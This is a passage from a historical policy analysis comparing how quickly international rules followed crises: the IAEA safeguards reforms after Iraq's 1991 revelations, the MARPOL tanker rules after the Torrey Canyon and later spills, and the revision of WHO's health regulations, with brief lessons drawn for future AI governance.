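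The conference met on 9 February 2015 and could not agree on the amendment. Opponents, including Russia and the United States, argued that it would add little to the existing text, that two thirds of the parties might take a long time to ratify it, and that it could leave countries with different obligations under the same convention. Hans Wanner, the head Swiss regulator, told the meeting that "too many countries" would have been unable to ratify it for domestic reasons, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

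The parties instead adopted a declaration, almost four years after the accident. It calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants throughout their lives and for timely improvements where reasonably practicable. The declaration did not need ratification and is not legally binding.

In the NEA article, Burns argues that governments did better to concentrate on technical standards and practical improvements than on amending treaties. National regulators did act quickly, which supports his view, but he was serving on the regulator of a country that had opposed the amendment. The French minister Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet took the opposite view in 2011, saying that civil nuclear safety was a cross-border problem. Many states feared that tougher international measures would violate their sovereignty, according to Eco-Business' *France says world needs tougher nuclear safety measures*.

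The response to Fukushima may have been weaker partly because the accident caused no significant release of radioactivity outside Japan. Three Mile Island had not affected other countries either, and it too produced only soft law. Chernobyl contaminated several countries, which gave their governments a direct interest in binding rules for neighbouring states. But three accidents are too few to confirm this explanation, and by 2011 the main conventions already existed, so there were fewer gaps to fill.

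The European Union made a similar safety objective binding on its members in a directive of July 2014. That was three years and four months after Fukushima and seven months before the conference in Vienna rejected the Swiss amendment. The EU already had the power to issue binding safety rules for its members' plants and had issued a directive in 2009, so it could amend that directive without a new treaty.

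## Nuclear inspections after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working towards a nuclear weapon while the IAEA was regularly checking the country's declared nuclear sites. Within eight months the agency's Board had reaffirmed its existing power to inspect undeclared places and asked governments for earlier information about new plants. The Board took almost six years to approve the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors new powers in countries that accept it. Several countries with substantial nuclear programmes still have not.

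### What inspectors could check before 1991

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepting safeguards, the agency's checks on nuclear material. The IAEA's Board approved a model agreement in April 1971. Under it, a government declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check that nothing is missing.

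These agreements apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use, including any that a government has hidden, but the procedures suited only declared material. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. A government did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could legally build most of the plant in secret. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) found that the agency had also given little attention to the possibility of undeclared work. The US Department of Energy funded the study, which describes American leadership as essential to the reform, so it is probably more reliable on the sequence of events than on who deserves the credit.

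On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to accept inspections that went far beyond its safeguards agreement. The first team began work on 14 May, less than six weeks later. The Council was again the fastest route, but these inspection powers applied only to Iraq, which had just lost a war.

The IAEA had been inspecting three declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that weapons need) in other buildings on the same site. Iraq also had larger plants elsewhere, and it had no firm duty yet to report the ones still under construction.

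Iraq at first said it had nothing to declare. In June 1991 its officials turned inspectors away from two sites and removed equipment from them. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), and on 18 July the agency's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

The lags here are measured from Iraq's admission on 7 July, but the weakness was older. The people who wrote the 1971 model had considered undeclared material. At least one government suspected an Iraqi enrichment plant before the war, but governments did not pass such evidence to the IAEA.

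### Old powers, reaffirmed within eight months

The model agreement already allowed the IAEA to request a "special inspection", including at an undeclared site, if it lacked the information it needed to do its job. Officials had come to see such requests as confrontational. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one special inspection, which Romania itself had requested to clear up a previous government's actions.

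In autumn 1991 the IAEA's staff proposed that the Board confirm the agency's right to carry out special inspections and ask for earlier information about new plants. The Board had already decided to consider such measures by February 1992, according to Mayhew (2023). On 25 February it reaffirmed the right but added that special inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". Germany and Belgium were disappointed that it did not mention intelligence from governments.

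At the same session, the Board asked governments to provide design information much earlier. They were to tell the IAEA about their programmes for new plants and send a full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). The agency did not need a new treaty for this, but it still had to approach governments one by one to change the technical arrangements attached to each country's agreement. In February 1993 the Board added a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and exports of certain equipment.

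The IAEA first tried to use the reaffirmed inspection power against a government's wishes in North Korea in 1993. The government had declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples from its plant indicated several operations, and American satellite images showed two structures that appeared to be disguised waste stores. Blix, still the IAEA's director general, requested a special inspection. Although the rule fully covered North Korea, the government refused, even when the Board demanded the inspection, and threatened to leave the NPT. The Security Council could not make it comply, and inspectors did not get in.

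### Programme 93+2 and the limits of the old agreements

In April 1993 an advisory group of safeguards experts recommended several ways of finding undeclared activities. The IAEA set up a programme to test them and work out their costs and legal basis, and called it Programme 93+2 because it was to report within two years. Twenty countries offered to help with field trials.

The most important technique was environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the particles on it. These can show how far uranium has been enriched nearby, or whether plutonium has been separated. The agency had first used the method in Iraq, and then used it to obtain the evidence against North Korea's declaration.

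When the Board discussed the programme's proposals in March 1995, much of the argument was about what the existing agreements allowed. The staff replied that the Board could interpret them generously, but that the IAEA could not reinterpret them alone, because each was a contract with a particular state. To get some measures into use sooner, the staff then separated those that the IAEA could introduce under existing agreements (Part 1) from those that needed new legal authority (Part 2).

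In June 1995, almost four years after Iraq's admission, the IAEA's Board accepted the plan to go ahead with Part 1. Inspectors could take environmental samples wherever they already had access. The agency would also make more use of public information, unannounced inspections and equipment that sends data to Vienna.

The legal basis for sampling was a clause in the 1971 model agreement that permitted "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". This let the agency adopt new techniques if it could show that they worked. A similar clause in the charter of an AI inspectorate could let it do the same without another round of ratification.

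Inspectors began taking samples under the new plan in 1996. By the end of June 1997 they had taken samples at eight enrichment plants in five countries and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 countries, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Paperwork moved more slowly, and by the end of July 1996 the agency had received 25 replies to a questionnaire it had sent to 59 governments and two regional bodies, according to its 1996 report of the same title.

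Part 1 took four years to adopt, even though it needed no ratification. Field trials took up some of that time. Governments also worried about the cost and about how far the IAEA's role would expand. Germany feared that the agency would look like an "international police force", and India spoke of "police on the prowl".

### What the Model Additional Protocol added

The staff circulated a first draft of a protocol in November 1995. On 14 June 1996 the Board set up a committee to negotiate the text, and representatives of 61 states attended. The committee met for a total of less than 30 days, over four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved the protocol on 15 May 1997. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the speed of these talks to the preceding five years of review. Formal negotiation also took up a small part of the total time after Chernobyl.

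The United States complained in June 1996 that governments had already been examining the issues for more than five years. But many of them had objections. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might face inspection. Developing countries feared that the IAEA would pay for inspections by cutting technical aid. Japan and many other countries without nuclear weapons wanted the nuclear powers to accept obligations as well. Germany changed its position only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl, according to Oliver Meier, a researcher cited by Rosenthal and colleagues.

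The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT eventually accepted at least some of the measures. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those that concerned their links with countries without nuclear weapons. Negotiators also dropped a proposal that governments report trade in dual-use items, which have both nuclear and other uses.

| | Safeguards agreement, after the 1995 changes | With an additional protocol |
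|---|---|---|
| What a government declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, research without nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, buildings on nuclear sites, exports of certain equipment and future plans |
| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities, or elsewhere through a special inspection | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places when they need to resolve a question or inconsistency |
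| Where they can take environmental samples | Places they can already enter | Other places as well |

Under the protocol, inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours if already on the site for another inspection. At Tuwaitha, these terms would have let inspectors visiting a declared laboratory also enter the building next door.

### How the protocol spread

The Board's approval of the model protocol did not bind any country. The director general invited each government to conclude its own protocol. The Board then had to approve each one, and in many countries parliament had to ratify it. According to Labowitz in *The Model Protocol Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, more than 120 safeguards agreements were in effect. They were almost identical, but the IAEA still had to add the protocol to each one separately. Australia's protocol was the first to enter into force,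 on 12 December 1997, almost six and a half years after Iraq's admission.

The figures below come from the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

| End of year | Protocols in force | Years since Iraq's admission |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | At least 11 | 9½ |
| 2005 | At least 59 | 14½ |
| 2010 | At least 102 | 19½ |
| 2015 | At least 125 | 24½ |
| 2020 | 136 | 29½ |
| 2024 | 143 | 33½ |

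The earlier figures are minimums because the list gives only the latest date for Britain and for several countries that replaced their own protocols with a joint European one. Growth has slowed sharply, with seven additions in the four years to the end of 2024. At that rate, the total would be about 146 by the end of 2026.

By 30 April 2004, almost thirteen years after Iraq's admission, the protocol probably covered most of the large nuclear industries in countries without nuclear weapons. It had entered into force in Japan in 1999, Canada in 2000 and South Korea in February 2004, and it did so in Germany and most other members of the European Union on that day. Wide coverage came later if every country is counted equally. The IAEA's dates suggest that the share of states without nuclear weapons that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol passed half in 2010. At the end of 2024,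 137 of these 188 states had both, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

Even the United States, which had pressed hard for the protocol, signed its own in June 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009. Brazil had proposed in 1996 that no protocol should take effect until 50 or 60 were ready. Even the lower threshold would have delayed all of them until 2004.

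By the end of 2024, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria had not signed a protocol, and Algeria had signed but not ratified one. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil has not signed because it opposes, on principle, making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards.

Iran is harder to classify. It signed the protocol in December 2003 and has never ratified it, but applied it provisionally until February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021. Counts of signatures therefore include Iran, but counts of protocols in force omit it even for the roughly seven years when inspectors were using the new powers there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) stated that, until Iran applies the protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material. Iran was also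 the only country with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that was not applying the 1992 rule on design information.

### Existing powers and new consent

| Response | Adoption | In force or in use | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspections reaffirmed | 7½ months | Already in force; North Korea refused one in 1993 | All states with a full safeguards agreement, on paper |
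| Earlier design information | 7½ months | As each government changed its technical arrangements | Every country with significant nuclear activities except Iran by 2026 |
| Part 1 measures | Almost 4 years | About 5 years | Sampling in at least 26 countries after 6 years |
| Model Additional Protocol | 5 years 10 months | 6 years 5 months | Almost 13 years by size of nuclear industry; 19 years for half of all states without nuclear weapons |

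The two sets of measures from Programme 93+2 differed much more in how long they took to implement than in how long they took to adopt. Two years after the Board's decision, the IAEA had taken samples in 26 countries under Part 1. The protocol took seven years after its approval to cover most of the large nuclear industries.

The faster measures were also weaker. Samples from a declared building can reveal work elsewhere on the same site, so Part 1 might have exposed some of what Iraq was doing at Tuwaitha. It would have been much less useful for finding the plants in other parts of the country. The protocol gives inspectors a better chance of finding such plants, but Iraq did not bring its own protocol into force until October 2012, more than 21 years after it admitted to the programme.

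## Tanker pollution rules after the Torrey Canyon

Governments took sixteen and a half years after the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* to bring MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, into force. After another tanker, the *Erika*, broke up off France in 1999, they tightened MARPOL's rules on tanker hulls, and the change took effect in less than three years. Both responses went through the same organisation and dealt with the same industry, so comparing them is a better test of the legal procedure than comparing, for example, aviation with nuclear power.

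### From the wreck to the first conventions

The *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil to Wales when it struck a reef between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly on 18 March 1967. The ship lost its whole cargo, and oil fouled beaches in Britain and France. A Liberian board of investigation blamed only the master's negligence, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*.

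Britain called a special session of the Council of IMO, then known as the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO). Reuters (1967) reported that officials from 16 countries attended the two-day meeting in London that May. The Council drew up a plan covering the design and operation of tankers, as well as the legal questions the wreck had raised about whether a country could act against a foreign ship in trouble outside its waters and who should pay for the damage. According to Hansard (1967), the record of debates in the British parliament, a legal sub-committee had already met by late June, and the British government had promised to write a working paper.

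The legal half of the plan produced results first. On 28 November 1968 IMCO's Assembly adopted *Convening of a Conference on "Torrey Canyon" Matters*. A year later, two years and eight months after the wreck, the conference adopted two conventions. One allows a coastal state to intervene on the high seas when an accident to a ship threatens its coast with oil. The other makes the shipowner liable for pollution damage even if the owner was not negligent, at first up to $14 million per incident. Some delegates thought the liability limits too low, according to IMO's *Liability and compensation*, so in 1971 states adopted a third convention that set up a compensation fund paid for by oil importers.

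These conventions were slow to take effect, though faster than MARPOL. A list of treaties by Directemar (2017), Chile's maritime authority, shows that the intervention and liability conventions entered into force in May and June 1975, just over eight years after the wreck. The fund convention followed in October 1978, after eleven and a half years. The first gave coastal states a right to intervene, and the other two dealt with who would pay after a spill. None of the three required anyone to rebuild a ship or a port, which probably explains why they took much less time than the rules meant to prevent spills.

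### Six and a half years to a text

In 1969 the Assembly decided to hold a conference on marine pollution in 1973, so about four of the six and a half years between the wreck and the adoption of MARPOL were due to a schedule that governments had chosen. Officials spent that time preparing a draft with about twenty articles and a set of technical annexes. Delegations from 71 countries met in London on 8 October 1973 and adopted the convention on 2 November, less than four weeks later. The experts took about as long over the two nuclear conventions after Chernobyl.

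The new convention, MARPOL, covered much more than accidents. The delegates considered routine discharges a bigger threat than wrecks, though wrecks attracted more attention. After unloading its oil, a tanker filled some of its dirty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, washed others, and pumped oily water overboard. MARPOL limited the oil a new tanker could discharge on a ballast voyage to one part in 30,000 of its cargo, or about four tons for a ship the size of the *Torrey Canyon*. The 1954 treaty on oil pollution would have allowed twice as much under amendments adopted in 1969. MARPOL also required the largest new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that the water never touched oil. Other annexes covered liquid chemicals, packaged harmful substances, sewage and garbage.

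The delegates postponed one of the hardest questions, who could prosecute a polluter. Under the 1954 treaty, only the state where a ship was registered could do so, and these states had little interest in punishing their own fleets. The United States and Canada proposed that any country whose port a ship entered should be able to prosecute, wherever the discharge had happened. Most delegations opposed this, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Enforcement 1973 Marine Pollution Convention* (1976), and most of the opponents argued that it would prejudge a coming conference on the law of the sea. The final text allows coastal states to prosecute for discharges in waters under their jurisdiction but leaves the high seas to the state of registration. The article, written from an American point of view, presents this outcome as regrettable and describes repeated attempts by countries with large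 fleets to weaken the convention. But the concessions did remove some reasons for shipping nations to stay out.

### Why ratification stalled

To take effect, MARPOL needed ratification by fifteen states that together had at least half of the world's merchant shipping by gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. By December 1976, more than three years after its adoption, three states had ratified it. ECOLEX's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* lists ratifications by Jordan in March 1975, Kenya in September 1975 and Tunisia in May 1976. Together they had less than one per cent of world tonnage, according to Perwira Pelayaran's *Prevention of pollution from ship* (2017).

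Counting tonnage made sense because, under the 1954 treaty, ships registered in non-member countries avoided costs that their competitors had to pay. A country with a large fleet would be more willing to join if it knew that its main rivals were joining too. The drawback was that dozens of small countries could ratify without bringing the convention into force. But this can't have been the main obstacle in 1976, because the convention was also twelve short of the required number of states, which shows that governments of every size were holding back.

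The chemical rules were a large part of why states were slow to ratify MARPOL. States could leave out the annexes on packages, sewage and garbage, but they had to accept the oil and chemical annexes together. A government that was ready to regulate oil tankers could not do so under MARPOL without also accepting chemical rules that it did not yet know how to carry out. The chemical annex listed about 250 substances. Ships had to deliver their residues to reception facilities on shore until the concentration fell below a set limit, so governments would need to make sure that ports had these facilities. Perwira Pelayaran's history describes the technical problems in this annex as a major obstacle to ratification for some states.

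Reception facilities were a problem for oil too. Ports had poor facilities for oily water, and port authorities and terminals resisted the changes, according to *What life was like before MARPOL*, a trade-press column in Baird Maritime. The column adds that negotiators had to specify equipment for measuring and separating oil before manufacturers had invented it. It gives no cost figures. There is later evidence that reception facilities mattered to governments, at least for chemicals. When the parties amended the chemical annex in December 1985, before it had taken effect, one of their aims was to reduce the need for these facilities (IMO 2008).

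IMCO had set up a permanent committee on the marine environment to deal with these problems. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the committee spent most of its first six sessions on technical issues that it had to resolve before enough states would ratify MARPOL. Meanwhile, the United States was using existing laws to apply some of MARPOL's provisions to American and foreign tankers in its ports.

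Amending the 1954 treaty was also slow. The 1969 amendments, which tightened the limits on oil discharges, did not enter into force until 20 January 1978, according to i-law's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil*. They took more than eight years to collect enough acceptances.

### The accidents of 1976 and 1977

On 15 December 1976 the tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and spilled its oil. A week later a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the damage, and the Senate Judiciary Committee published the hearing as *Oil Spill Off Nantucket, Massachusetts* (1977). Several other tankers had accidents in or near American waters that winter.

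President Jimmy Carter announced the American response on 17 March 1977 in his *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress*. He asked the Senate to approve MARPOL, more than three years after its adoption, and called for a special international conference before the end of the year. But he also ordered officials to write rules within 60 days for all tankers above 20,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) that called at American ports, whatever flag they flew. New tankers would need double bottoms, and all tankers would need separate ballast tanks. The Coast Guard would board every foreign tanker at least once a year and could turn away those that failed inspection. Other governments therefore had to consider that their shipowners might face American rules if they could not agree on international ones.

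The conference met in London from 6 to 17 February 1978, fourteen months after the *Argo Merchant* spill. Delegates agreed that new tankers above 20,000 deadweight tons must have separate ballast tanks, placed to help shield the cargo in a collision or grounding. The 1973 text had required separate tanks only above 70,000 tons. The conference rejected double bottoms for new tankers and separate ballast tanks for existing ones, according to Resources' *An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath*. Owners of existing crude oil tankers could wash their cargo tanks with crude oil, which leaves less oily water to dispose of. The United States then adopted very similar rules. The American threat probably helped to convene the conference quickly, but the United States dropped its most expensive demands when other countries refused them.

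The delegates put these changes in a protocol to MARPOL, which they also used to rescue the convention. Because the 1973 text was not yet in force, they could absorb it into the protocol, so a state that joined the protocol also accepted the amended convention. The chemical rules would not bind states until three years after the protocol entered into force, which gave governments time to solve the technical problems. The delegates kept the rule that entry into force would come twelve months after fifteen states with half the world's tonnage had joined, as the text of the protocol published by i-law shows.

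Soon afterwards, on 16 March 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tons of oil, more than any ship before it. The tanker was only four years old and met all the international safety requirements then in force. Even so, more than four years passed before enough states joined the protocol. Italy joined on 1 October 1982, according to ECOLEX's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL)*. Its fleet seems to have completed the required tonnage, because the combined treaty entered into force a year and a day later, on 2 October 1983.

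### Sixteen years or seven

| Step | Date | From the *Torrey Canyon* | From the *Argo Merchant* |
|---|---|---|---|
| States adopt MARPOL | 2 November 1973 | 6 years 7½ months | Before the accident |
| States adopt the protocol | 17 February 1978 | 10 years 11 months | 1 year 2 months |
| Oil rules enter into force | 2 October 1983 | 16 years 6½ months | 6 years 9½ months |
| Chemical rules enter into force | 6 April 1987 | 20 years | 10 years 4 months |

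Counting from 1967 is the fairer way to measure how long governments took. The *Torrey Canyon* started the work that led to MARPOL, and delegates could finish in eleven days in 1978 because they were amending an existing convention. Counting from 1976 leaves out almost all of that work and the three years in which hardly any states ratified the convention.

The shorter count is also useful because it measures how quickly a second crisis can revive a stalled treaty. Governments took fourteen months to agree on changes to the treaty and more than five and a half years after that to bring them into force.

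The count starts in 1967 because governments began working on a general replacement for the 1954 treaty that year, and because the wreck was a sudden shock with a clear date, as a future AI crisis might be. There is also a case for an even earlier start, since governments had known about routine oil discharges since before the 1954 treaty.

The sixteen-year figure may slightly overstate the delay for ship design. According to IMO, the protocol's construction standards applied to tankers ordered after 1 June 1979, more than four years before the treaty entered into force. An owner who ignored them risked having a nearly new ship that broke the rules once the treaty took effect. Some shipyards may therefore have built to the new standards about twelve years after the wreck. Crews had no similar incentive to limit discharges at sea early, because the treaty would not apply to oil discharged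 before it took effect in 1983.

The tonnage condition had the advantage of ensuring that the treaty covered at least half of the world's merchant tonnage on the day it entered into force. By contrast, the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol came into effect one country at a time and took years to reach most large nuclear industries.

### Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez

Once MARPOL was in force, governments could change its technical annexes through the opt-out procedure and no longer had to wait for each other to ratify each change.

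The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 35,000 tons of crude oil. Szepes cites estimates that the spill killed 250,000 seabirds and cost more than $3.5 billion to clean up. The United States acted first, and its Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, seventeen months after the accident. The act required new tankers using American ports to have double hulls, with two layers on both the sides and the bottom, and set a timetable for retiring single-hulled tankers.

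On 6 March 1992, almost three years after the accident, IMO's environment committee adopted double-hull rules for the rest of the world. They entered into force on 6 July 1993 and applied to new tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more ordered after that date. On most of these ships, the required gap between the two layers was up to two metres. Builders could instead use a design with double sides and an extra deck halfway up the cargo tanks. This design keeps the pressure of the oil below that of the sea outside, so if the bottom is holed, water tends to flow in instead of oil flowing out.

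Sixteen months passed between adoption and entry into force. The 1969 amendments to the older oil treaty also dealt with pollution from tankers, but states had to accept them explicitly, and they took more than eight years to enter into force. This is about the closest like-for-like comparison of the two procedures in the history of shipping, and it strongly favours opt-out rules.

The American law is a likely reason governments agreed to double hulls in 1992 after rejecting double bottoms in 1978. The opt-out procedure cannot explain that change. In 1978 the United States had settled for what other governments would accept, but by 1992 its double-hull requirement was already law. Owners who wanted to carry oil to the United States, one of the world's largest importers, would need double hulls on new ships anyway, and a common rule would stop competitors elsewhere from building cheaper ones.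 The *Exxon Valdez* spill may also have changed some governments' minds, so the order of events does not prove that the American law was decisive. Agreement on this kind of protection took fifteen years from Carter's proposal for double bottoms in March 1977.

The new rule applied to existing ships much more slowly. Tankers that did not meet the 1978 protocol's standards had to have double sides and a double bottom by age 25, while those that did could sail unconverted until age 30. A single-hull tanker delivered in the first half of 1996 could therefore have stayed in service until 2026, 37 years after the *Exxon Valdez* accident.

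### The Erika and the Prestige

Two more accidents led governments to shorten that timetable. The *Erika*, an ageing single-hull tanker loaded with heavy fuel oil, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999. In March 2000 the European Commission proposed that the European Union set its own faster timetable for removing single-hull tankers from its ports, modelled on the American one. IMO's members adopted a faster global timetable on 27 April 2001, and the EU wrote a matching one into law in 2002.

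The IMO timetable set 2007 as the final year for the oldest category of single-hull tankers and 2015 for the rest. It also required special structural inspections of older ships that stayed in service. Some governments could let newer single-hull ships under their flags operate until 25 years after their delivery, but port states could refuse them entry.

In November 2002 the *Prestige*, another single-hull tanker carrying heavy fuel oil, broke up off Spain. This time the EU acted before there was an international agreement. Its tighter rules took effect in October 2003, about six weeks before IMO's environment committee adopted similar ones. The committee brought the final phase-out years forward to 2005 and 2010 and banned larger single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil as soon as the amendment took effect.

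| Accident | Adoption of new hull rules | Entry into force | Wait after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Almost 3 years | 4 years 3½ months | 16 months |
| *Erika*, December 1999 | 1 year 4½ months | 2 years 8½ months | 16 months |
| *Prestige*, November 2002 | Almost 13 months | Almost 2 years 5 months | 16 months |

The last column is the same each time because the procedure largely fixes it. The time to adoption fell from almost three years to about one, probably in large part because the task was smaller. In 1992 governments had to decide how a safe tanker should be designed and how long owners could keep the others, while in 2001 and 2003 they mostly had to change dates in a timetable. Pressure from the EU gave them a reason to act quickly, since single-hull tankers shut out of European ports might otherwise have moved to other countries' waters.

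The opt-out rule therefore explains only part of the drop from sixteen years to less than three. It explains most of the reduction in the wait after adoption, which fell from almost ten years for MARPOL's oil rules to sixteen months for the hull amendments. Some ships did not have to comply as soon as the rules took effect. Under the 2003 amendment, governments could still allow some single-hull tankers that passed a structural inspection to sail until 2015 or the age of 25, whichever came first.

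### Sewage, garbage and air pollution

States could not use the faster opt-out procedure to amend MARPOL's optional annexes until each annex had enough ratifications to enter into force. The garbage annex entered into force on 31 December 1988, fifteen years after states adopted it, and the annex on packaged substances on 1 July 1992, more than eighteen years after adoption.

The sewage annex took almost thirty years to take effect, from November 1973 to 27 September 2003. Algeria accepted it in January 1989 and then waited more than fourteen years for it to take effect, according to the list of parties in Treaty Database's *Annex IV to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution*. The Bahamas, which has one of the largest ship registries, did not join until 2017. The text was out of date when it took effect. About six months later, on 1 April 2004, IMO's members adopted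 a revised version and gave existing ships until 2008 to comply.

The 1973 drafters handled difficult subjects in two ways, and both caused delay. They made the chemical rules compulsory, which held up the oil rules as well. Making the sewage rules optional kept them from delaying the oil rules, but left governments with little reason to hurry over sewage. Anyone drafting an AI treaty that covers several risks would face the same choice. The 1978 solution, which made the harder part compulsory but started it later, worked better than either, though the chemical rules still took effect six months later than planned.

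Air pollution is a clearer test of whether an existing treaty makes new rules quick, because MARPOL had been in force for fourteen years when states adopted an annex limiting sulphur and nitrogen oxides from ships' exhausts on 26 September 1997. States added the annex through another protocol, which again needed ratification by fifteen states with half the world's merchant tonnage. It entered into force on 19 May 2005, seven years and eight months after adoption. In that time governments adopted both the *Erika* and *Prestige* amendments and brought them into force. The annex may have been slower partly because no single disaster had created pressure for rules on exhaust gases, but the procedure also mattered. When IMO's members amended the annex in July 2005 to add the North Sea to the areas with stricter sulphur limits, they could use the opt-out rule, and the change was in force sixteen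 months later.

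## The revised International Health Regulations and SARS

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had an opt-out rule since its constitution took effect in 1948, so its health regulations do not have to wait for ratifications as MARPOL did. Its members still took ten years to agree on new rules about the international spread of disease. The work began in May 1995 and was years behind schedule by 2003, when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from China to other countries. SARS was a new disease that killed nearly one in ten people it infected. Members adopted the revised International Health Regulations in May 2005.

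### Three diseases and little compliance

WHO's members adopted the first version of the regulations in 1951 and gave them their present name in 1969. The rules were meant to stop diseases from crossing borders while disrupting trade and travel as little as possible. A government had to tell WHO about any outbreak of a listed disease. In return, the rules limited the measures that other governments could take against its travellers and goods.

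The original list of diseases that governments had to report had six entries. By 1981, when members removed smallpox because a vaccination campaign had wiped it out, only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left, so governments did not have to report AIDS or Ebola. The American law professor David Fidler points out in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (2005) that the first international conference on infectious disease had discussed the same three diseases in 1851.

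Governments routinely broke both parts of the bargain. Many did not report outbreaks because they feared losing trade and tourism, and others imposed restrictions well beyond the permitted maximum. When plague broke out in India in 1994, the reaction abroad cost the country an estimated $1.7 billion, according to WHO's *Global Crises* (2002). Such losses gave other governments a good reason to hide their own outbreaks. WHO officials were already complaining about the problem in the late 1960s, according to Fidler.

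If a government did not report an outbreak, WHO could do very little, because the rules allowed it to act only on official reports. It published news of a listed disease without such a report just once, when cholera reached Guinea in 1970, and the director-general admitted that the regulations did not support this. In the 1980s WHO argued that the regulations prohibited countries from demanding AIDS-free certificates from travellers, but governments generally ignored it.

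On 12 May 1995 WHO's members, meeting as the World Health Assembly, told the director-general to prepare a revision of the regulations. The Assembly was worried that infectious diseases were resurging and that air travel could spread them quickly. AIDS had become a pandemic, and tuberculosis and malaria were returning. But no single disaster like the Chernobyl explosion or the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* prompted the decision.

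### A draft based on syndromes

Experts met in December 1995 and proposed replacing the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, or groups of symptoms. A doctor can recognise an acute haemorrhagic fever, for example, before a laboratory identifies the virus, so governments could report new diseases as well as known ones. The experts also wanted WHO to use information from non-governmental sources.

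A working group met five times over the next two years, and WHO sent governments a provisional draft dated January 1998. The draft listed five syndromes and a category for others, and proposed a committee that could give binding rulings when one country accused another of excessive restrictions.

Fidler (2004) writes in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations* that the draft "did not meet with widespread approval". The proposal for binding rulings soon failed. Meanwhile, WHO was testing syndrome reporting in 22 countries, a trial it ended in March 1999. According to WHO's *Global health security* (2001), the countries had difficulty reporting syndromes, and a syndrome could not be linked to fixed rules for controlling its spread. For instance, cholera and food poisoning can both cause acute diarrhoea but require very different border measures.

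WHO spent about four years on an approach based on syndromes, then replaced it with a more ambitious duty to report any event that could become an emergency for other countries. By 2001 it was considering chemical and nuclear risks as well as infections. Officials would need a test they could apply quickly to an unfamiliar event, so in May 2001 WHO asked a Swedish institute to develop the criteria. WHO also had to ensure that broader health rules would not conflict with world trade law.

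The target date for finishing the revision moved from May 1998 to 1999, then to 2000, 2003 and 2004. The opt-out procedure could not prevent these delays, because members had not yet agreed on a text.

### WHO's practice moves ahead of the law

In 1997 WHO informally set up a network to find outbreaks without waiting for governments to report them. Its staff collected information from laboratories, the news media and electronic discussion groups, and checked it confidentially with the country concerned. In 2000 WHO formalised the arrangement as the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN).

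By January 2001 WHO had investigated 745 reports in this way. Between January 1998 and March 2002 it identified and investigated 538 outbreaks of international concern in 132 countries, including outbreaks of meningitis and anthrax, which the regulations did not cover.

WHO sometimes described the regulations as the legal framework for this work. Fidler says this was wrong, because the regulations did not authorise WHO to collect information from unofficial sources or on unlisted diseases. Members accepted the practice anyway, and in May 2001 the Assembly expressed support for working with non-governmental and private partners on outbreak alerts.

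The network also gave governments a reason to report outbreaks. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2002) reports that the country that had the largest recorded Ebola outbreak to that date notified WHO as soon as doctors suspected the first cases. WHO sent help, and the country's borders stayed open. This is WHO's account of its own programme, and one outbreak does not prove that governments in general had become more open.

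The network's success gave the drafters of the revised regulations a working model, but Fidler suggests that it may also have made new rules seem less urgent. WHO could already collect rumours and question governments without them, although it could not make a government answer. A modest AI body could start collecting incident reports in the same way, provided its charter did not limit it to information from governments.

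### What SARS changed

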